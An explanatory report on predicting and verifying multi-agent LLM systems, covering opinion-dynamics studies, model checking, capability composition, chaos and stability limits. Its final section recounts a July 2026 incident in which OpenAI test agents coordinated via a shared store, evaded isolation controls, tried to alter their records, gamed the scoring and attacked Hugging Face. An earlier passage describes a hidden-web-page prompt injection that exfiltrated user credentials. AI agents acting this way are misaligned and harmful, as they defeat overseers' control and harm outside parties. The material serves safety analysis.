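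For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each has a critical size above which full agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models are old, and the critical size rose with ability, so current models may be able to agree in much larger groups.

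A cap on the number of agents would therefore do little to stop agents from following one another, because it would keep groups at the sizes where they most easily reach full agreement. This applies to choices where neither option is better. The formula failed even for the words "yes" and "no", because the models favoured "yes" too strongly.

Larger groups can also be easier to predict. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used the naming game, in which agents try to match a partner's word. Each agent chose between two words and remembered its last five games, which allowed 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word given each possible memory, then used this table to simulate populations without calling the model again.

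Chance mattered less as the population grew. With one pair of words, the share of runs in which GPT-4o populations settled on the same word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% across four increasing population sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. So when identical agents make a simple choice, a large group may be more predictable than a small one.

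Tests of a small group can still lead to wrong predictions about a large one. With another pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. For two pairs, large Llama populations often failed to settle on either word. The mean-field equations explain this for one of the two pairs. In them, agreement on either word is unstable, so a few dissenters are enough to undo it.

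### When agents exchange arguments

Agents in the experiments above saw only counts, lists or past choices. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) let agents write to each other. They ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents for eight rounds, using four models. Each group discussed either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement to accept or reject. Agents had different expertise or personal profiles, and their prompts specified which of their contacts were friendly and which were unfriendly.

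El and colleagues fitted a formula to the changes of opinion in some of the groups, instead of questioning agents separately, and tested it on questions they had not used to fit it. The formula calculates an agent's probability of answering yes from the opinions of its friendly contacts, the opinions of its unfriendly contacts, and its own leaning. It does not use the arguments in the messages.

The scoring was set up so that repeating each agent's current opinion would be right 50% of the time. The formula scored 75–86% when it was given every agent's actual opinion in one round and predicted the next. It scored 61–77% when it was given only the starting opinions and had to predict all eight rounds. It also worked on kinds of network that were absent from the fitting data, though its scores there ranged from 60% to 89% when it was given only the starting opinions.

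A further test used 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek V4 Flash, both newer models. The formula scored about 80% when predicting one round ahead and about 70% when predicting from the start. But on the maths questions, knowing which agents were linked did not improve predictions from the start. A simpler formula, in which every agent follows the group's average opinion, scored slightly higher, at 71% against 67%.

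El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and links. The four runs often ended differently, for example with a clear majority in one and a split in another. But the formula closely predicted the frequency of each type of outcome, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for maths questions and 5 for political ones.

### Why better predictions of individuals may not help

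In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these runs, leaving out those with inconsistent records. The study tested whether information that improves predictions of each agent's next opinion also improves forecasts of the whole group. Itkin fitted a series of simple models, each using different information, and tested them on new questions.

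Knowing the opinions of an agent's contacts improved individual predictions in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. It also improved group forecasts of the share of agents saying yes, but only by about 1.6 percentage points on new questions. When both the questions and the networks were new, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations but made no clear difference to group forecasts.

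In one combination, with Llama agents discussing political statements on new networks, adding contacts' opinions improved individual predictions but raised the average error of the group forecast from about 21 percentage points to 27. A model that ignored other agents had the worst individual predictions of the three models but a group error of only 9 points. Itkin chose this case because it was striking, so it shows that better individual predictions can accompany worse group forecasts, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

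One reason is that errors in individual predictions can cancel out or add up. Suppose each member of one half of a group says yes with probability 0.9, and each member of the other half with probability 0.1, so on average 50% say yes. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is poor at predicting individuals but right about the group. A model that predicts 0.9 for the first half and 0.2 for the second is much better on individuals, but it forecasts that 55% will say yes.

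Feedback can then make the error larger. A model predicting one round ahead starts from opinions that agents really held, but in a forecast of several rounds, it starts each round after the first from its own predictions. If it wrongly predicts that 55% of agents will say yes in the first round, its forecast for the second round has agents reacting to a majority that doesn't exist, and those reactions affect its forecast for the third.

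A standard result in probability theory connects the two kinds of accuracy. If D is the total mismatch between the true and predicted probabilities over all agents and rounds, including a term for agents whose choices vary together, then the error in the expected share of agents saying yes is at most √(D/2). Reducing D lowers this limit but doesn't necessarily reduce the error, which may already be far below it.

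The ceiling is also too high to be much use in practice. To guarantee an error of at most 5 percentage points, D must be no more than 0.005. Over eight rounds, 32 agents make 256 decisions, which leaves about 0.00002 for each. For an agent that is equally likely to say yes or no, that means predicting its probability to within about 0.3 percentage points. Asking a model 200 times leaves a standard error of up to 3.5 points, and reducing that to 0.3 would take more than 25,000 queries for each situation. Forecasts can succeed with far fewer queries, as Baumann and Starnini's did, but the only way to confirm that a forecast has succeeded is to compare it with real groups.

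Itkin also ran new groups with other models. Early results suggested that past opinions made forecasts worse for Gemma agents and better for Qwen agents. Itkin then fixed the forecasting models in advance and tested them on 24 further statements. Neither effect clearly reappeared in forecasts from the starting opinions, so patterns found in one set of questions may not hold in another.

Observing the start of a run sometimes gave better forecasts than a detailed model. After observing three rounds of the Qwen groups, Itkin forecast the next three from only two numbers: how likely an agent saying yes was to say yes again, and how likely one saying no was to switch. The squared error was about a tenth of that of a model that included every link and had been adjusted to the same three rounds. For Gemma, neither method had a robust advantage. An overseer who can pause a group after a few rounds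 may therefore get a useful forecast with little effort, provided that those rounds do no harm.

### What a fixed composition would supply

These forecasts depended on several conditions that the researchers controlled. An assembly whose composition is written down before it runs would meet some of those conditions.

| What the forecast needs | Evidence | Would a fixed composition supply it? |
|---|---|---|
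| Known models and instructions | Critical group sizes ranged from about 30 to over 1,000 across models | Yes, if it records exact versions and wording |
| Known links | Forecasts failed without the number of contacts | Yes, if the list of links is complete |
| A known subject | The gun post spread differently from the others | No |
| Few possible choices | Agents had two options | Only if their permissions are very narrow |
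| No learning during the run | Agents had no memory, or a short one | Only if they start afresh for each task |

Some of these forecasts don't require a complete list of members. Baumann and Starnini's theory uses the number of agents that have each number of contacts, but not the agents' identities. It could also cover an open group if every newcomer ran the same model with the same prompt and had a number of contacts within the measured range. For this kind of forecast, a strict rule about which agents may join could be as useful as a fixed list of members.

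Mean-field theory is least useful for the small groups that a cap of ten would allow. It works best with many similar agents, because chance differences between them average out. The furniture company's five agents all have different jobs, so no typical response could stand for all of them. But the company can run all five together 1,000 times on old delivery records and count how often each outcome occurs, which would be far more expensive with 10,000 agents.

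### Memory, tools and long tasks

Flint and colleagues' experiment comes closest to agents with memory, but testing every possible memory soon becomes impractical. With two words to choose from, each remembered game has four possible results, because the agent and its partner each chose a word. An agent that remembers up to five games therefore has 1,365 possible memories, and one that remembers up to ten has about 1.4 million. With ten words, even five games give about 10 billion. An agent that remembers whole conversations has far too many possible memories to test them all.

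Tools and long tasks make a group harder to predict. None of these experiments let agents write files, run programs or start other agents. A coding agent can take thousands of different actions, and each one may change what it and the other agents see next. Kim and colleagues' formula covers agents with tools, but it predicts only success rates.

Researchers may not need every detail of an agent's situation. Baumann and Starnini suggest starting with a simple response curve and adding features, such as a persona or the agent's history, until the forecast matches a simulation of the full group. At each stage, the remaining gap between forecast and simulation would measure how predictable that design is. This method still requires running the full group at least once, and a forecast that matches on one set of tasks might not match on another.

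Researchers could already try to answer some narrow questions about groups of agents with tools, such as how badly agents like Anthropic's would flood a shared system by checking for a free slot. They could tell a single agent that the system had turned it away once, 10 times or 100 times, and measure how soon it tried again. From those delays, they could calculate the load that 10 or 1,000 such agents would create and compare it with the load in a real run. The forecast would miss anything else the agents did, such as writing a program to check for them, unless the researchers had included that among the possible responses.

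## What mathematics says about checking and forecasting interacting agents

Experiments show what groups of agents did in the runs researchers tried. A proof can cover every possible run, but only for a mathematical model simple enough to reason about. Several such models are much older than language models. They are relevant to whether a program can check a group exhaustively, whether a group of safe agents is itself safe, whether small differences grow, and how many links a group can have before it becomes unstable.

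### Checking every state of a group

Model checking can prove that a system never reaches a bad state. A program starts from the system's initial state, follows every possible step, and looks for a state that breaks a rule. If the number of states is finite, the search eventually ends. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gave an efficient method for checking several processes running at once. Its running time is proportional to the length of the rule and to the size of the graph of joint states, where a joint state records what every process is doing.

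The furniture company could describe its delivery system this way. Suppose the checker marks a script as approved, the coder may edit the script at any time, and the executor runs any script with the mark. The rule is that the executor must never run text the checker hasn't seen. The program would soon find a run that breaks this rule, in which the coder edits an approved script and the executor runs the new text. If the company then made every edit remove the mark, the program would search every state and find no such run, which gives an assurance that no number of successful tests can give.

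But the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten states each have 100,000 joint states, while 20 such agents have 10²⁰. Checking a billion states per second, the program would need a fraction of a second for five agents and about 3,000 years for 20. The limits are even tighter in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that systems for verifying an agent's plans could handle only 5 to 30 actions. Only two of the studies verified groups of agents, and both treated the group as a single machine instead of modelling agents that act at the same time.

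### Groups of unlimited size

Suppose the company wants proof that its rule will hold no matter how many helpers the coder starts. A program could check a group of 10 helpers, then 11, and so on, but it would never finish. Apt and Kozen (1986) showed in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the general problem is undecidable, which means that no program can tell for every design whether a rule holds at every group size.

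No program can tell in every case whether groups of agents of every size are safe, meaning that they never reach a bad state. A standard proof uses agents to build a Turing machine, which is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each agent stores one square of the tape, and neighbouring agents pass control to each other as the machine moves along it, so n agents can run any computation that needs n squares. The bad state is the one in which the computation halts. A computation that halts uses a finite number of squares, so a large enough group will reach the bad state. If the computation runs forever, no group will reach it. A program that could tell whether groups of every size are safe could therefore tell whether any computation halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

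This is the clearest formal reason to prefer finite groups of agents. If a group has a maximum size and each agent has finitely many states, a complete check is possible in principle.

Undecidability means that no method works for every design, but methods can still work for particular kinds of design. Some of these rely on a cutoff, a number c such that if a group of c agents obeys a rule, groups of every size obey it too. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) defined a class of systems for which they could establish cutoffs and demonstrated the method on a robot example.

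*Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) notes that a cutoff exists for any system and any rule of this kind. If some group size breaks the rule, the smallest such size is a cutoff, and if none does, any size is a cutoff. Finding a cutoff is hard, and it may be too large to be useful. In one of the paper's examples, no process can reach a certain state unless there are at least 16 processes, so testing every group size up to 15 would miss it.

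Groups of unlimited size can be easier to check than groups of fixed size. If agents are interchangeable, a checker needs to know only how many are in each state. For 20 agents with 10 possible states each, this reduces 10²⁰ joint states to about 10 million. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) notes that counting agents this way makes many problems decidable. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) gives the example of a question about processes that share memory. The question is PSPACE-complete when the number of processes is fixed, but when the number is left open it is in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is easier. An open group of identical agents with a simple protocol may therefore be easier to verify than a closed group of 20 specialists.

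### What a checker can prove about language models

A single language model has far too many states to list. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it can receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Limiting the number of agents therefore doesn't make it practical to check everything they might do.

Engineers can avoid this problem by leaving the model's inner workings out of the proof. They assume that the model may take any permitted action at any time, and check whether the surrounding software still prevents the bad state. In the delivery system, the proof would hold whether the coder edited an approved script by mistake or to deceive the checker. But this method can only prove that a rule holds if software enforces it. It could show that no email goes out before approval, but not that the emails are accurate.

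Proofs of this kind depend more on having the system's composition written down than on having few agents. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, methods that check a system before it runs need a finite workflow specified in advance. One tool checked workflows with 5,000 steps in under a second, but only for single agents. Someone also has to write the rules in a formal language, and mistakes in those rules can make a proof worthless. When software translated rules from English into one common logic, 44% to 86% of the translations had the intended meaning, depending on the method.

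Some questions are undecidable even when the list of agents is fixed. For example, a company may want to know whether two agents could together force a certain outcome, whatever the others did. An efficient method exists if every agent can see the whole state of the system, but the problem is undecidable if agents see only part of it and remember everything they have seen. The second case is more realistic, because agents can't see each other's internal reasoning. If each agent has a fixed amount of memory, it has a finite number of strategies, and a program could in principle try them all. Drexler's short tasks would help here, provided that agents couldn't use a shared library as extra memory.

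### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Checking agents separately would avoid having to check every combination of their states, but it can miss dangers that arise from their interactions. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that this can happen even when one organisation controls every agent.

Permissions are a simple example. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is the source of Hyland and colleagues' rule against combining private data, untrusted web content and outside communication in one agent. The rule guards against an attack that works because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a web page. The attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three permissions.

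Now suppose a company gives each permission to a different agent. One reads customer records, another reads web pages and a third sends email. A hostile page could cause the web agent to ask the records agent for the customer list and have the email agent send it out. A tester who checked every agent and every pair of agents would miss this leak, because it requires all three permissions and each pair has only two.

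*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. The model consists of a set of capabilities and rules by which some capabilities produce others. An agent is safe if no sequence of these rules leads from its own capabilities to a forbidden one. Suppose two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, together produce a forbidden capability f. An agent with only one of them is safe, but two agents with one each can together reach f. This can't happen if every rule needs only one capability, because one of the agents could then reach on its own anything the group could reach.

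Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, and that security researchers have long studied how combined privileges cause harm. He works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers his method. He found that 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools included a step that required two or more capabilities at once. This suggests that such combinations are common, but not that they are usually dangerous.

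In Spera's model, adding capabilities never takes any away, so if a whole group of agents is safe, every smaller group within it is safe too. A company with 20 agents can therefore pool their capabilities and calculate once what they could reach together, instead of testing roughly one million subgroups. This test takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rules. The company needs a complete list of capabilities and must know which combinations are dangerous. The test may reject a safe group, because it assumes that every agent can use every other agent's capabilities. If no links connect two clusters of agents, the company can test them separately.

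A cap of ten agents would not prevent such leaks, which need only two or three. One link between agents can be enough, as the security company PromptArmor showed with an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity, which Willison described. Instructions hidden in tiny type on a web page caused Google's Gemini model to collect login details and code from the user's files and send them to the attacker's site through a browser subagent.

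### Contracts between agents

Assume-guarantee reasoning allows engineers to check agents one at a time without ignoring the others. They write a contract for each agent, stating what it may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee in return. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, give the basic rule for two components, M₁ and M₂:

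1. M₁ guarantees property P whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption A.
2. M₂ satisfies A without any assumptions of its own.
3. Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

For example, let M₁ be the executor, and let P be the rule that no unchecked script runs. The assumption A is that every script with a valid digital signature has passed the checker. The executor satisfies the first step if it runs only scripts with a valid signature. The rest of the system satisfies the second if only the checker can sign scripts and any edit invalidates the signature. The coder can then write any script without affecting the proof.

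Suppose 20 agents with ten states each work in a chain, and each relies only on a promise from the one before it. If a five-state model can represent each promise, checking the agents one at a time takes 20 checks of about 50 joint states each, or about 1,000 in total, instead of the 10²⁰ joint states of the whole chain.

The hard part is choosing the assumption A. If A is too weak, M₁ may break P even when A holds, and if A is too strong, M₂ won't satisfy it. Cobleigh and colleagues automated the search with a program that proposes an assumption, tests both steps, and uses any counterexample to improve its next proposal. The search always ends, and they used it on part of the software for an experimental NASA Mars rover.

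The basic rule doesn't allow two agents to rely on each other, as agents often do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts, in which each agent may assume that all the others will keep theirs. But if two agents each promise to behave as long as the other does, both can misbehave without breaking their promises. One way to prevent this is to prove that no agent can be the first to break its contract. Maier showed in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that if a circular rule of this type never approves an unsafe system, there are some safe systems that it can't prove safe.

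Nobody can prove that a language model will comply with a contract, so software has to enforce it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does this for agents' tool calls. In one example, the contract requires the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. Software monitors the calls and reports whether the contract has failed or an obligation is still pending.

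Enforcing rules for single actions may not be enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. Agents can get around blocks, for example by making up identification numbers. A contract should therefore also cover the result of the whole task.

Contracts make a fixed list of members less important. A company could admit any newcomer and the proof would still apply, as long as the company's software held the newcomer's actions to the same contract and the contract covered all the newcomer's links.

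### Chaos among learning players

A system can follow exact rules and still be hard to forecast. In a chaotic system, two runs that start almost identically move apart exponentially. A starting gap of d₀ grows to about d₀e^(λt) after t rounds, until it nears the largest size the system allows, where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies the reasoning of single language models, treats a positive λ as a defining sign of chaos. Better measurements help little. If λ is 0.1 per round, measuring the starting point 1,000 times as accurately extends a forecast by only ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 rounds.

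Two players are enough for chaos. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied players learning rock–paper–scissors. Each player gradually raises the probability of moves that do better than its average and lowers the others. If xᵢ is the probability of move i, its rate of change is

xᵢ × (expected payoff of move i − the player's average payoff)

When ties have zero payoff, the probabilities follow regular, repeating patterns. When one player gains from a tie and the other loses, some starting points lead to chaos. This happens even though the equations contain no randomness and the players, rules and payoffs are all fixed, so a complete specification would not make long-range forecasts possible.

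Adding players to a game can make chaos more common. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) simulated players that learned from past results in games with random payoffs. Play tended to settle down when players forgot quickly and responded weakly to payoffs, but often cycled or became chaotic when they had long memories and responded strongly. In games with many possible moves, the range of these settings for which play settles down shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

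This is a better mathematical argument for a cap than the two-player result, but it applies only loosely to language-model agents. Agents in one company usually share a goal, so their payoffs are far from random. Most also don't adjust their probabilities over thousands of rounds, because their parameters stay fixed during a run and only the text they read changes. Agents that set prices and adapt to their competitors are probably the closest match.

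### Small changes in groups of language models

Researchers have begun to look for similar effects in language models. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness, so that repeated runs were identical, and then changed only the wording or formatting of each question, using 20 versions with the same meaning. Across 12 questions, the preferences of committees given different versions usually moved further apart as the discussion went on, and the final recommendation often changed. Agents that answered once without discussion were often less sensitive to the wording.

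In a second set of tests, which used commercial models, the runs still differed even with the randomness setting at zero and the same wording every time. Shimao and colleagues measured the average distance between runs and calculated how fast its logarithm rose from round 3 to round 20. The results for one health question show how much a committee's composition matters.

| Committee of five | Growth rate per round | Implied growth over 17 rounds |
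|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, separate roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, separate roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

All four committees had the same number of agents, so a cap on that number would affect them all equally. Giving the agents separate roles made a committee of identical models less stable and a committee of different models more stable. Shortening the agents' memory from the last 15 arguments to the last 3 lowered the growth rate in all four scenarios tested.

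These figures don't prove chaos, and Shimao and colleagues don't claim they do. Growth by a factor of five or less is too small to establish an exponential pattern. The commercial systems may also have introduced new differences in every round, which would make runs diverge even if the discussion didn't amplify them.

A later experiment helps explain how a small change can spread. When a model always picks its highest-scoring token, a small change can make it pick another if the top two are nearly tied. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) slightly altered a model's internal activity at selected points in a discussion. The text soon changed in 11.8% of trials at near-ties, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the top token had a clear lead. They followed 15 of the changed texts to the end, and three led to a different final decision.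 Because they had selected these 15 cases, the result shows that one changed word can alter a decision, but not how often it does.

Interaction between agents can increase or reduce the effect of a change. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, describing the same personality in a different style cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. Against simple programmed opponents, the same change shifted cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by about 9 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

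Part of the increase may come from the choice of opponents. Three of the four programmed opponents could not respond to anything the agent did. The fourth copied the agent's last move and would make a better comparison on its own.

Other experiments found that communication can make agents steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of agents played four repeated games with and without exchanging messages. Messages made their behaviour more consistent in 71 of 96 comparisons and less consistent in five. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found that long debates tend to settle into patterns characteristic of the models taking part. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that groups settle within a range set by the agents' underlying beliefs, which can be estimated from their discussions.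 The range of likely outcomes may therefore be predictable even when the exact path is not.

Recorded messages can sometimes replace a live partner when testing an agent. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) connected two copies of GPT-2 so that one received the other's messages but could not influence it. One category of output rose from about 4% of the receiver's rounds to 25%, although it remained rare in the sender. Recorded messages from a third copy had nearly the same effect. GPT-2 is tiny and dates from 2019, so current models may behave differently. But if the result holds for them, a company could test an agent on recorded messages before linking it to others. It should vary the order of the messages, since reversing the same five messages led to different answers in the study.

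### May's limit on size and links

The ecologist Robert May offered a simple argument that large, closely linked systems tend to be unstable. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), May considered a system of n members near a steady state. Each member would return to normal by itself after a small disturbance, at a rate of 1. Each possible link exists with probability C, and its strength is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For large n, disturbances almost certainly die out if

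σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly grow if σ√(nC) is greater than 1.

Each member has about nC incoming links. Some push it one way and some the other, so their effects partly cancel and their combined strength grows only as σ√(nC). The system is stable if this combined effect is weaker than the members' own tendency to return to normal. The eigenvalues of the matrix of links fill a disc of radius σ√(nC) around zero. The members' tendency to return to normal shifts the disc one unit to the left, so the whole disc lies to the left of zero, and the system is stable, if σ√(nC) < 1.

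If σ is 0.1, nC must be below 100. The limit is about 100 members if all are linked, and about 1,000 if only a tenth of the possible links exist. Either way, each member has about 100 incoming links, so the formula supports a limit on links per agent more directly than a limit on the number of agents. Stronger links lower the limit quickly. Doubling σ to 0.2 reduces it from about 100 fully linked members to about 25.

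The main objection is that designed systems aren't random. An engineer chooses which agents are linked, and the agents' influences may not cancel out. The same type of calculation gives very different limits for some designed groups, even when every link has strength 0.1.

| Design | Largest stable group |
|---|---|
| All agents linked, each pushing the others in its own direction | 10 |
| Orchestrator and workers that push each other in the same direction | 100 |
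| Orchestrator that immediately pushes back against workers' errors | No limit |
| One-way chain | No limit |

In the fully linked group, the influences add up to 0.1 × (n − 1), which reaches 1 at 11 agents, whereas May's formula would allow about 100. The difference matters for copies of one language model because they tend to agree, so their influences are more likely to add up than cancel. The limit of ten agents matches Davenport's cap only by coincidence, since links half as strong would give a limit of 20.

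A good design can also allow more agents than May's formula does. An orchestrator that corrects errors immediately can keep any number of workers stable. If its corrections arrive a full round late, however, it can overcorrect, and the limit of 100 may return. A one-way chain is stable at any length, but a mistake can still pass along the whole chain once, as with the threshold for spreading errors.

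It is also unclear what σ would be for language-model agents. Researchers could estimate it by slightly changing one agent's output and measuring how much each other agent's output changes in response. The estimate would apply only near a steady state, such as routine work on weekly delivery reports. Agents searching for a new proof may have no steady state, and a group that reliably returns to the same answer may still be wrong.

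## How isolated OpenAI agents formed a collective in July 2026

The mathematical results above all assume a correct description of the agents and their links. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's description was simple but wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 of them formed an organisation that nobody had specified, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

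Two reports published on 26 August 2026 describe what happened. Wijk and colleagues, of the AI evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, wrote one after investigating on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI wrote the other, a technical report.

### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no access to the data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but it let them all fetch software from one internal store. This store was shared state, and the agents used it to leave one another messages.

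They had done so before. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it, and more agents soon began leaving notes. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use of the store brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

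Within a day, agents were exchanging messages again. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help, which started what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it. Agents also got around the controls meant to isolate them and tried to hide their conduct.

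The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

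### The planned and the actual composition

| Part of the composition | OpenAI's plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Each agent a separate system | One system, with about 95% of the attackers running an unreleased research model and 5% running GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Number | One per system | About 1,200 |
| Roles and permissions | Solve one assigned task | Coordinators, recruiters, toolmakers and volunteers for risky experiments |
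| Links | None | One main message board and several smaller channels |
| Rules for admitting agents | None needed | Any agent that found the board could join |

So OpenAI's plan already met Davenport's cap of ten. Most agents kept to the plan. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents used the board.

Agents that had stopped running also influenced the group, because the store kept what they had written. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access to the store. A complete list of the agents running that day would have omitted the earlier agents whose material they used.

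### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the main board started, its founder met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer took over much of the organising. It sent hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at deceiving the test's automated scoring.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to other agents. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

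The coordinator was influential, but other agents sent 90% of assignments, and different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents joined the attack without orders. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 hoped to learn something about the scoring and 25 had a direct assignment (an agent could have several reasons). Shutting down one leader might stop a group in which every message passes through an orchestrator, but it probably would not have ended this project.

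Agents developed rules to avoid spoiling each other's work. An agent could claim a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an agent wanted to email a real person for access to some data and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed this as improper, and the first one complied. But in another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none, and went ahead.

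Some habits spread by copying. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it. After agents began to worry about impersonation, at least 19 of them adopted a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and sometimes pressured them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs this way.

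Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the answer to their task in a way they expected to disqualify them. One described its sacrifice as "rational" for that reason. The agent that had proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt at the last minute because it judged the risk to its score too high.

The agents were probably wrong to think they would be disqualified. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but after reading the research paper on the test, they expected the scoring to include a check on how they got them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in their answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about it. False claims also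 spread among agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but in groups of only three or four.

### Swarm or tribe

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were trying to steal the answers. Cotra was surprised by the size of the group, how much the agents messaged each other, how readily they helped each other and their attempts to alter their own records. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra was also struck by how closely the agents studied the scoring, and compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage.

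Gizmodo quotes another AI safety researcher, Alex Mallen, who was surprised by "the degree of altruism" among the agents. Many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, which is good evidence that they helped each other. But when investigators analysed why 100 of the agents joined the attack, helping others was a reason for only 21 of them.

Morris (2026), who studies how groups of people form norms, thinks the agents behaved more like a tribe than a swarm, as he explains in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours without a leader or shared plan. Early humans, in his account, first copied their peers, then made sacrifices for shared ideals, and finally built institutions that kept a community going. He thinks the agents went through the same steps in days.

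The description fits well, but the sequence is less clear. Sacrifice and continuity both appeared on the morning of 9 July, within about half a day of the first message, when the first agents took risks for the group and the founder handed its work to a successor. Language models also learn from a lot of human writing about teams, managers and projects, so the agents may have reused human habits rather than developed them afresh.

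The choice of word matters in practice. Separating the members of a crowd can break it up if they only react to their neighbours, but a group with written records can recover because newcomers can learn from them what their predecessors knew. This happened at least once after 13 July, when later agents rediscovered the board and adopted its method of signing messages.

### How much the investigators could see

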